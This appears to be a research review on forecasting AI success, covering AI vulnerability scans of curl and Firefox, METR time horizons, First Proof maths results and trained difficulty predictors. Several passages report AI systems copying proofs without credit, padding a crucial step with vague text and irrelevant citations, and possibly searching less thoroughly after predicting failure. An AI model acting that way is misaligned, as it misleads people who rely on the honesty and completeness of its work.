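Mozilla has seen no flaw among these that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Such researchers reason through the code and find flaws that fuzzers miss, but few people can do this and it takes them a long time. Fuzzing also covers some parts of Firefox much better than others. The flaws may have survived because nobody with the right skills had read those lines carefully. Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved. Both they and Mozilla made their judgements after seeing the answers.

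### curl: one vulnerability, then a dozen

curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, is nearly thirty years old and runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reports what AI has found there in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and other posts on his blog. Programmers have rewritten the average line of its code about four times, and the project had already published 188 vulnerabilities.

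In May someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl, and the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted only one as a vulnerability, with low severity. Three were false alarms, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier AI tools and called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

At the top of its report, the model wrote that finding anything in the most heavily tested parts of curl was "unlikely", and the scan found nothing there. It is unclear whether the model predicted this result or wrote the note after searching. It may also have searched those parts less thoroughly because it expected to find nothing there.

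curl's history of human testing may not be the only reason for the small number of finds. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, of which Stenberg thinks a dozen or more were for published vulnerabilities. The first tools had many more easy bugs to find, he writes, and finding new ones is slowly becoming harder. Searches by earlier AI systems are themselves an ex-ante feature, and one that a forecaster in 2024 would hardly have needed.

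Yet the Mythos scan's few findings were a poor guide to how many flaws were left. By late May, halfway through the release cycle, the project had confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities for its next release. Security reports were arriving at more than one per day, about double the 2025 rate. Stenberg does not say how many of the twelve came from AI, but he writes that security researchers now use it extensively.

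Heavy testing may have reduced the severity of curl's flaws more than their number. The last curl vulnerability rated high-severity dates from October 2023. In another round, 41 of 45 AI findings pointed to problems, but Stenberg described their severity as trivial. Firefox has also had years of fuzzing and expert review, but nearly two thirds of the 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 found in it were high-severity.

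The raw totals exaggerate the difference between the two programs, because Firefox is much larger. At one vulnerability per 178,000 lines, 271 vulnerabilities would require about 48 million lines of code. Mozilla did not publish how many lines the model searched, so we can't calculate a comparable rate for Firefox.

### Advance ratings without a published score

Before searching a project, Anthropic also had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. These ratings are ex-ante features, and Anthropic could check them against thousands of finds. Carlini and colleagues describe the scale without saying how many flaws turned up at each rating, so we don't know whether a file rated 5 was much more likely to contain a flaw than one rated 3.

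To measure how well the ratings predict where flaws will be found, Anthropic would have to compare finds per run, and give the low-rated files enough runs to make the comparison meaningful. Total finds at each rating could mislead, because the searches started with the highest-rated files. Suppose every run has a 3% chance of finding a flaw, whatever the file's rating, and the top-rated files get 800 out of 1,000 runs. We would expect 30 finds, 24 of them in the top-rated files, even though the ratings have no predictive value.

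### A thousand projects and no breakdown by age

No published study appears to relate the features of a project known before a scan to how often AI finds flaws in it. The closest evidence is a set of totals in the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, about 20 per project. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and judged 90.6% to be real.

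The update does not break these numbers down by project age, size or earlier testing. The average of 20 could mean that most projects had about 20 flaws, or that a few neglected ones had hundreds and the well-tested ones almost none. Anthropic also chose software that underpins much of the internet, so the sample probably contains few obscure programs to compare with the famous ones.

Later figures raise doubts about how many of the findings are real. About five months after the project began, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public list of findings. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but only 2,736 were on the list. Developers had fixed 202 of those, while Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked 2 as duplicates. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, therefore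 questions Anthropic's claim that about 91% are real.

These counts are consistent with the 91%, since the withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 9% of the list, but they don't confirm it. Most of the listed findings were still waiting for a fix, and developers may yet reject many of them. However, repairing a flaw takes longer than withdrawing a report, so early counts will make the findings look worse than they are.

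Severity is even less certain. Of the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two highest categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Experts hired by Anthropic had agreed with Claude much more closely, giving exactly the same rating in 89% of 198 earlier cases. The result of comparing old and new projects could therefore depend on whose ratings are used.

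A study of features known before the search would need data on every project that a model searched, including those where it found nothing, and the number of runs on each. As in mathematics, people seldom report the failures.

### CyberGym and other tests of known flaws

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because they use a fixed list of tasks and count failures. CyberGym, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. VentureBeat reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

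Such a task exists only because someone has already found the flaw. Researchers can grade its difficulty by, for example, the size of the repair or the length of the input that triggers the flaw, but these measures are available only after the flaw is known. The benchmark also can't include flaws that everyone has missed, which may be difficult in different ways. Carlini and colleagues add that a model may simply remember a published flaw from its training, which is one reason they began searching for unknown ones.

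A high score on known flaws is also not enough to predict how often a search of ordinary code will succeed, because that depends on how often there is a flaw to find. In a single run on each entry point in the OSS-Fuzz projects, Mythos Preview produced a crash from about 9% of them. Nobody knows what share of the entry points lead to a flaw that could cause a crash. If 10% do, the model found nearly all of those flaws, but if half do, it missed more than four out of five.

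## Software and research tasks: human time and questions with hidden answers

CyberGym's difficulty measures describe a flaw that someone has already found. The time a skilled person needs to finish a task is a more general measure. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, uses it to estimate how often a model will succeed. It works fairly well over a wide range of tasks, but people can only guess how long an open question will take.

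### From human time to a chance of success

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, that METR assembled. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. In a 56-minute task, a programmer writes a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Seven machine-learning tasks take eight hours each. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and each model tried each task about eight times.

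The team then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the model's chance of succeeding at a task, and t is the typical time taken by the people who succeeded at it. METR fits h and β for each model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR calls this the model's *50% time horizon*. The number β determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

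OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. Taking a factor of five gives β ≈ 0.86 (with natural logarithms) and these predictions:

| Time a person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 93% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

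A model with a horizon of 110 minutes therefore can't necessarily do everything a person can do in that time. The 110 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, and the model may finish them much sooner.

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or roughly a sevenfold increase per year. At that rate, a horizon of 110 minutes would grow to almost 13 hours in a year. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that even the updated set has few tasks the latest models fail. This makes the horizons of the strongest models increasingly hard to measure.

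### How well human time predicts AI success

Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. This relationship is much stronger than any reported for software flaws. But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000. Models nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and usually fail at the longest, which would produce a high correlation even if human time predicted little about success among tasks of similar length.

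Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked for this by fitting a curve that could bend to existing data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was almost flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so knowing that one task takes a person 3 minutes and another takes 25 barely helps us predict which will be harder for AI. Outside that range, AI difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. We don't know whether this trend continues for tasks that would take several months or years, as many open questions would.

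For some tasks, human time is also a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that simple spatial reasoning is quick for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly finish some tasks that would take people extremely long. Kwa and colleagues found that even after they accounted for human time, models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38. Some other feature of the tasks must therefore matter too.

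### Messy tasks

One candidate is what METR calls *messiness*. The team had noticed that models struggled when a task lacked clear feedback or required them to seek out information. It listed 16 properties of this kind, such as offering no way to check an answer before submitting it, involving a novel situation, or allowing irreversible mistakes. Two contractors and a researcher marked which properties each of the longer tasks had, and the count is the task's messiness score.

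The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Among tasks of equal human time, each additional property lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. A model with a 60% chance of succeeding at a task of average messiness would have about a 36% chance at an equally long task with three more of the properties. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that human time did not explain.

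Someone could judge most of these properties from a description of the task and its scoring, without solving it, so they are close to ex-ante features. But the team chose them partly because the models of the time seemed to struggle with them. Kwa and colleagues warn that this probably exaggerates the effect, and that the ratings may work less well for later models. Models improved on messy tasks about as fast as on tidy ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

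A small experiment by METR shows how easily such judgements can go wrong. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the instructions vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly that phrase, found nothing because the file called it the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

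### When people have to guess the time

METR's human times are ex-post features because they come from people who finished the tasks. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and METR left the failures out of the average. It suspects that this makes those tasks look shorter than they are. Open questions are an extreme case because every attempt so far has failed, so there are no completion times to average.

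For the 21 tasks without a successful timed attempt, METR's researchers estimated the time themselves. Mathematicians made similar estimates for FrontierMath: Open Problems. Nobody can check those estimates yet, but there is a little evidence on how well people estimate how long software tasks take.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer would need. METR timed its own contractors on six of them:

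| Annotators' estimate | Contractors' times | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (4 tasks) | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1–4 hours (2 tasks) | Both between 2 and 3 hours | 132 minutes |

METR had to convert "under 15 minutes" into a single number for its calculations and used 3.9 minutes, about eight times too low for these contractors. The estimates for the longer tasks were about right. Six tasks are too few to show that people generally underestimate only short tasks, but an error of this kind can make AI progress look faster than it is. With the annotators' estimates, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. For o1, a stronger model, the figures were 51 and 39 minutes. The horizon therefore seemed to double every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, roughly twice as fast as on METR's tasks over a similar period.

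The annotators' estimates may have been reasonable, because they were for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and METR's contractors had not. In a separate experiment on its own software, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Adding comments to ten files, for example, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. On the curve for a model with a 110-minute horizon, those times imply success rates of 93% and 54%.

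The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The models never completed the commenting job in 30 attempts. Experts who estimate how long a problem would take *them* may therefore make it look too easy for AI. Epoch AI asked contributors to estimate how long the best-placed mathematician would take, and that person is more like a maintainer than a contractor.

### First Proof: problems with unpublished answers

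Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by testing AI on questions whose answers have been found but not yet published. The AI can't look up the answer, and the people who found it can say how long they took. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these problems, unlike open ones, are known to be solvable.

First Proof is a project of this kind, with problems that mathematicians contribute from their own research. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could try ten problems for a week. AI solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but the organizers struggled to check some of the proofs and to tell how much people had helped the AI. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. He said this after the submissions were in, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast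 written beforehand.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves. They asked for problems that needed an unusual insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Before the tests, each contributor wrote a statement about the novelty, strategy and difficulty of the proof. The contributors also tried their problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. These models solved none of the ten problems.

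Four systems then took the test: GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, and three that university teams had built around existing models. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| Problem | Human effort, according to the contributors | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
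| 1. Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4. Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6. Lattice theory | 4–5 months | 2 of 3 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Quick with the contributor's earlier proof, perhaps years without it | 3 of 4 |
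| 3. Discrete probability | Hard to judge | 1 of 4 |
| 8. Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | No time given | 3 of 4 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. The best single system passed six and might have passed a seventh without a technical fault. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes this as getting "six or seven" basically right. GPT-5.5 Pro passed five at a total cost of $117, while one of the university systems also passed five but cost $4,799.

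The preliminary trials predicted failure poorly. GPT-5.5 Pro, which had five passes, was not in the trials and was stronger than the models that were. But Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every problem in the trials, and a system based on it later passed problem 7 with more time and a more elaborate set-up.

Human time predicted the results only for the easiest problems. All four systems solved the problem that had taken a few hours, and three solved the one that had taken several days. But two systems also solved the lattice problem essentially flawlessly, though it had taken two mathematicians four or five months. No system made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem, which had taken the equivalent of three or four full working days. Ten problems are too few to settle how useful human time is as a predictor, especially when three of the four systems rely mainly on the same model and tend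 to succeed and fail together.

The times are also debatable. Problem 1 took its contributors several days, but a referee thought that an expert who knew certain recent papers could have solved it in a few hours. Referees suspected that two of the AI systems had used ideas from those papers without citing them.

### One forecast with a number

Sam Payne and Jidong Wang were the only contributors who gave a probability of AI success, which they did for the matroid problem. They divided the proof into three steps. They gave a capable AI system a 60–70% chance of seeing that the answer was yes and constructing the required map, and a 40–50% chance of clearly verifying that the map worked.

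None of the four systems passed, and the verification was the main obstacle, as Payne and Wang had predicted. Two solutions had major gaps there or in nearby lemmas, and another replaced the crucial step with a vague paragraph and irrelevant citations. The fourth system tried to prove that the answer was no. These failures are only weak evidence for or against Payne and Wang's percentages. If each system had an independent 45% chance of passing, all four would fail about 9% of the time. Because the systems share a model, the real chance of four failures would be higher.

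Richard Schwartz predicted that, to solve problem 2, an AI system would have to find its own proof or else recognise that his published proof about paper Möbius strips was closely related and adapt it. Three systems adapted his proof, some of them line by line and without proper credit. Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that the systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results.

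But no system passed problem 10, even though its contributors described their proof as a version of a published argument about groups, adapted to von Neumann algebras, a kind of algebra used in analysis. They warned that such arguments often don't carry over easily. Predicting difficulty from resemblance would therefore require judging how hard the adaptation is, and these contributors could judge it because they had already done it.

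The contributors wrote all the First Proof statements before any AI attempt but after solving the problems, so the statements are ex-post features by the definition used here. A forecaster facing an open problem would not know that the proof fits on eight pages. The length requirement and the guarantee that a solution exists probably also make First Proof easier than a set of open problems from the same fields.

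### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents had much more freedom in how to answer than they would with a mathematical problem, where the statement to be proved is given. The first question was whether changes to a language model's internal weights can break its "personality" into traits that people can measure and control separately. The second was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a certain kind of prediction model becomes less accurate on new data, before the right answers for those data are known.

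The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the questions and knew that publishable answers existed. They also helped set the computing budgets. Claude Opus 4.8's task was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had six days, $3,000 for its own use and additional money for experiments.

The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, unconvincing experiments. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried the detector question with different software, used up its money in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

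The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But both found basic faults, such as conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, so bias is unlikely to explain such low scores.

Unusually, the team had collected predictions before the runs. Twelve collaborators knew how the agents would work but had not seen the research questions.

| Prediction | Collaborators' view | What happened |
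|---|---|---|
| The authors would rate the paper a weak accept or better | Median chance of 30% | They rejected both |
| The agents would produce at least minor findings of interest | Median chance of 60% | They did |
| The agents would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected it | They did |
| The agents would get stuck on technical errors | 9 of 11 expected it | They solved all but one such problem themselves |
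| The agents would review their own work productively | Half expected it | They found the faults but didn't fix the main ones |

The collaborators were right to think rejection more likely than acceptance. But with a 30% chance of acceptance, two independent papers would both be rejected 49% of the time, so the outcome is little evidence of whether the 30% figure was accurate. The collaborators hadn't seen the research questions, so they were in effect estimating a base rate for questions of this kind, and their forecasts could not show whether people can tell an easier question from a harder one.

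### Inventing a training method

Some research tasks have a measurable goal but leave the choice of approach open. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents such a task, letting them run training experiments and build on whatever worked. In its previous experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on changes that people had already proposed. This time the agents had no internet access.

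The company had been especially unsure what to expect from the newest models. They differed greatly in how well they chose experiments, ran them and interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. The changes that worked all resembled ones in the literature. Agents can still score well without a new method. Kirgis and colleagues report that in an earlier Prime Intellect experiment, agents beat the human baseline for training a small language model.

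### Could anyone have rated the obstacles in advance?

METR had already rated one of them. Its 2025 paper estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 on the 16-point messiness scale, higher than any task it had timed. This estimate came more than a year before Kirgis and colleagues published their results, and it correctly suggested that the task would be hard for AI. But the range is too wide to give a useful probability. If each property on the scale lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points, AI would be 46 to 94 points less likely to succeed at writing such a paper than at an equally long task of average messiness. A strong model attempting a short project would have some chance of success at the lower figure but almost none at the higher one.

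The rating also covers research papers in general. Ranking individual questions would require rating each one separately, and the First Proof results suggest that this would be difficult. An unclear goal is easy to recognise from a problem's wording, but it wasn't associated with failure in those results. Problem 9 asked for "a combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers without specifying what would count as a good one, and three systems gave different interpretations that passed. Problem 4 asked for a proof of precise inequalities, and every system failed.

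People can also tell beforehand when feedback will be slow or missing, but this doesn't explain the two rejected papers very well. The agents could repeatedly consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed a different approach. The agents in Prime Intellect's test also got feedback from their experiments and still found no fundamentally new method.

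The need to choose an approach fits the failures best, but it is the hardest of the three to rate. Almost every research question allows several approaches, so a rater needs to know how many of them fail and how soon a researcher would notice. Months of work on the two machine-learning papers may have revealed this, but someone reading the questions for the first time would not know it.

The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two of the study's authors. The team's members still disagree about whether the problem was that the agents lacked creativity or that they had become too attached to their first conclusions.

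## Trained predictors: forecasting success from a task's description

METR's researchers rated messiness by hand, using properties they had seen models struggle with. Other groups have automated this kind of rating by collecting thousands of past results, turning each task's description into numbers, and training a statistical model to predict whether an AI system will succeed at a new task. These predictors do better than guessing, but they are less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task, and open problems are less familiar than anything in their tests.

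### Rating what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven concern mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five concern areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

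Each scale runs from 0 to "5+". For example, a puzzle might say that Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away, then ask where Sally will look for it. Answering requires working out what Sally believes, so the question might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. About one person in 10^(l − 1) should be able to answer a question at level l, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

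GPT-4o assigns the ratings from the text of the question, which makes them ex-ante features. It follows written guidelines with three examples for each level. When five people rated a sample of the questions, the agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The team rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. For each model, it trained a *random forest*, which averages the outputs of many simple decision trees, to predict the model's chance of success from the ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. For comparison, the team trained two predictors directly on the text, one using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words, and the other a version of the language model Llama.

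The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions in the test | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

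On new benchmarks, the predictor based on embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, probably because it had learned to recognise its training benchmarks instead of what makes a question hard. The predictor based on ratings lost less accuracy and was also well calibrated. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

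The ratings' accuracy fell more for some models than for others between familiar tasks and new benchmarks. The area fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for the stronger OpenAI o1. Zhou and colleagues partly blame a shortage of very hard questions. The best models often succeeded even at level 5, so the predictor had few failures to learn from.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this work for a wider audience, gives an accuracy of about 88% for forecasts of how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform. That figure may be the area under the curve on familiar tasks. An area of 0.88 doesn't mean 88% of the forecasts are right.

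### One number for the model and one for the task

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, is simpler. In its most basic form, it gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on a task of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance on a task of difficulty 3. METR's curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of the time humans take as the difficulty.

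Researchers estimate both numbers from a table of which models solved which tasks. This works badly for a task that no model has solved. Suppose five models with an ability of 0 all fail at it. The probability of five failures is 3% if the task's difficulty is 0, 78% if it is 3, and 99.98% if it is 10. A higher difficulty always fits the data better, so the failures show that the task is hard but not how hard. Any estimate then depends mostly on what the researchers assumed beforehand.

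In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) predict a new question's difficulty from its text, before any model has answered it. They used the answers of 172 language models to questions from 22 datasets. Llama-3-8B turned each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converted the list into a difficulty. The predicted difficulties fitted the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from those answers.

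Before training, however, the team removed every question on which all the models got the same result. This is reasonable because such questions have no well-defined difficulty, but it means the predictor was never trained on a question that every model failed.

Truong and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, that a question may be difficult for a language model that saw little similar text in training. If so, a famous open problem that appears in thousands of articles could look easier than an obscure one, regardless of how hard each is to solve.

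### Predicting from the problem statement alone

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to programming tasks in which an AI agent works on a whole codebase or computer system. A language model rated each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it needed. The researchers varied how much the rater could see and compared the results with a baseline that uses only the agent's average success rate, again measured by area under the ROC curve.

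| Benchmark | Ignoring the task | Problem statement only | Statement, code, tests and solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 |

On GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster, predictions based on the problem statement were no better than predictions that ignored the task. Most of the improvement came from including the solution. With all the other material but no solution, the score was 0.728. A forecaster can't read the solution to an unsolved task, so the middle column is more relevant, perhaps with a little added to its scores for the existing code.

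The baseline scores around 0.7 because the measure pools attempts by many agents. If you pick one successful attempt and one failed attempt at random, the successful one more often comes from a stronger agent, so knowing which agent made each attempt is enough to beat guessing. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) gave every task the same difficulty and got an area of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the area to 0.806, although neither method predicts which of two tasks in the same benchmark is harder.

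Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, which avoids the problem with agents. But the predictors' score of 0.84 could still come partly from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how well a predictor ranks the tasks within a benchmark. Their data cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics, web navigation and cybersecurity, and 497 agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote some reasoning about each task from its description, without carrying it out. Smaller language models then read that text, and the researchers calculated how uncertain these models were about each next token (a word or part of a word). The measure of uncertainty is the *entropy*,

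H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. The idea is that harder tasks lead to less predictable reasoning.

The next table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty.

| Features | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
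| Embeddings of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy according to one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

In a similar test, the combined predictor ordered 68% of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Its results varied so much across the new benchmarks that it was probably useless on some of them. However, the researchers estimate that it needs about a twenty-fifth as many tokens as running ten attempts at each task, so even a weak ranking could be useful to someone with thousands of tasks to sort.

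A text-based predictor also has trouble recognising a task that is impossible as stated. The predictor gave one task in SWE-bench Verified about average difficulty, but agents succeeded at it only 9% of the time. An audit by OpenAI had found that the task's description left out information the agents needed. Krsteski and Meyer propose using such gaps between predicted and actual difficulty to find faulty tasks, though researchers have to run the agents first to measure the gap.

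Zhou, Truong, Ge, Krsteski and their co-authors compare their predictors with other automated methods but report no comparison with human forecasters. We therefore can't tell from their results whether an experienced programmer would rank these tasks better or worse than the predictors do.

### Mathematics problems from school to the Putnam

*What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?* (Srivatsa and Kochmar, 2024), an early study, predicted whether a language model would always or never solve a given school math problem. Its best feature-based predictors were right 72% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. The 81% was for Mistral-7B, where answering "never" for every problem would have scored 78%. Several of the most useful features, such as the number of different arithmetic operations, came from the solution.

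In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) used much harder problems, from two collections of olympiad-level mathematics called HARP and Omni-MATH. They trained ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classifying text, to predict the difficulty level that human experts had assigned to each problem. It predicted the right level 42% to 57% of the time when trained and tested on the same collection, and 29% to 37% of the time when trained on one and tested on the other. All six levels were equally common in the tests across collections, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

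ModernBERT read a human-written solution along with each problem, so these figures don't measure prediction before a solution is known. It might well have done worse with only the problem.

Predicting the experts' ratings is also different from predicting AI success. Helzerman and colleagues collected 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for university students, and compared how human competitors and six language models did on them. The human scores closely followed the experts' ratings, with a correlation of 0.80, but the language models did about equally well at all three difficulty levels. Even a perfect prediction of the ratings would therefore have been little help in predicting which problems these models could solve. The models were fairly weak, such as GPT-4o mini, and the scores of stronger ones may follow the ratings more closely.

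### Which research idea will work better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters to predict which of two research ideas with the same goal would perform better on most of a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be, for example, two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules.

The team collected ideas and results from conference papers. It trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and added a tool that finds and summarises related papers. It then tested the system on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The system chose correctly 77% of the time, while leading models without this training were right about half the time.

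The untrained models may have done more than guess. The team asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and marked the answer wrong if the model changed its choice. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule.

For a human comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five people on each pair.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Share |
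|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system got seven more pairs right than the majority of experts did, but with only 45 pairs, that gap could be luck. The comparison does show that the task is hard for people, who spent about nine minutes on each pair and did no better than guessing.

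Wen and colleagues checked whether the system had simply learned to choose the newer idea, since authors usually publish methods that beat older ones. They found that it did about as well when the older idea had won. They also tested it on ideas from 35 unpublished projects, where it was right 63.6% of the time. Of their tests, this is the closest to a real forecast, although people had already run the experiments.

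*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses public leaderboards to measure how well research ideas performed, and finds that small models trained for this forecasting task can match or beat leading general-purpose models. It covers only natural language processing and does not establish whether researchers who chose ideas this way would get better results.

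People did better than AI on a different test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The right answers here are expert judgements rather than experimental results, which probably favours people. The 60% is also weak evidence of skill, because a guesser would score at least that high about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessers would do so more often.

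Three newer models did no better in a rerun of the test (Sarah Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, November 2026). Two scored near chance, and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With 92 pairs, luck alone often moves a score by about five points, so a result slightly below 50% would be consistent with guessing. But if general ability were enough to judge research proposals, we would expect these models to score well above 50%.

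### From solved tasks to open problems

None of these studies reports a test on open problems. Their tasks had known answers or an agreed way of grading the result, and the experiments on their research ideas were already finished. Some benchmark tasks may have been too hard for every AI system that tried them, but their designers usually knew that a solution existed.

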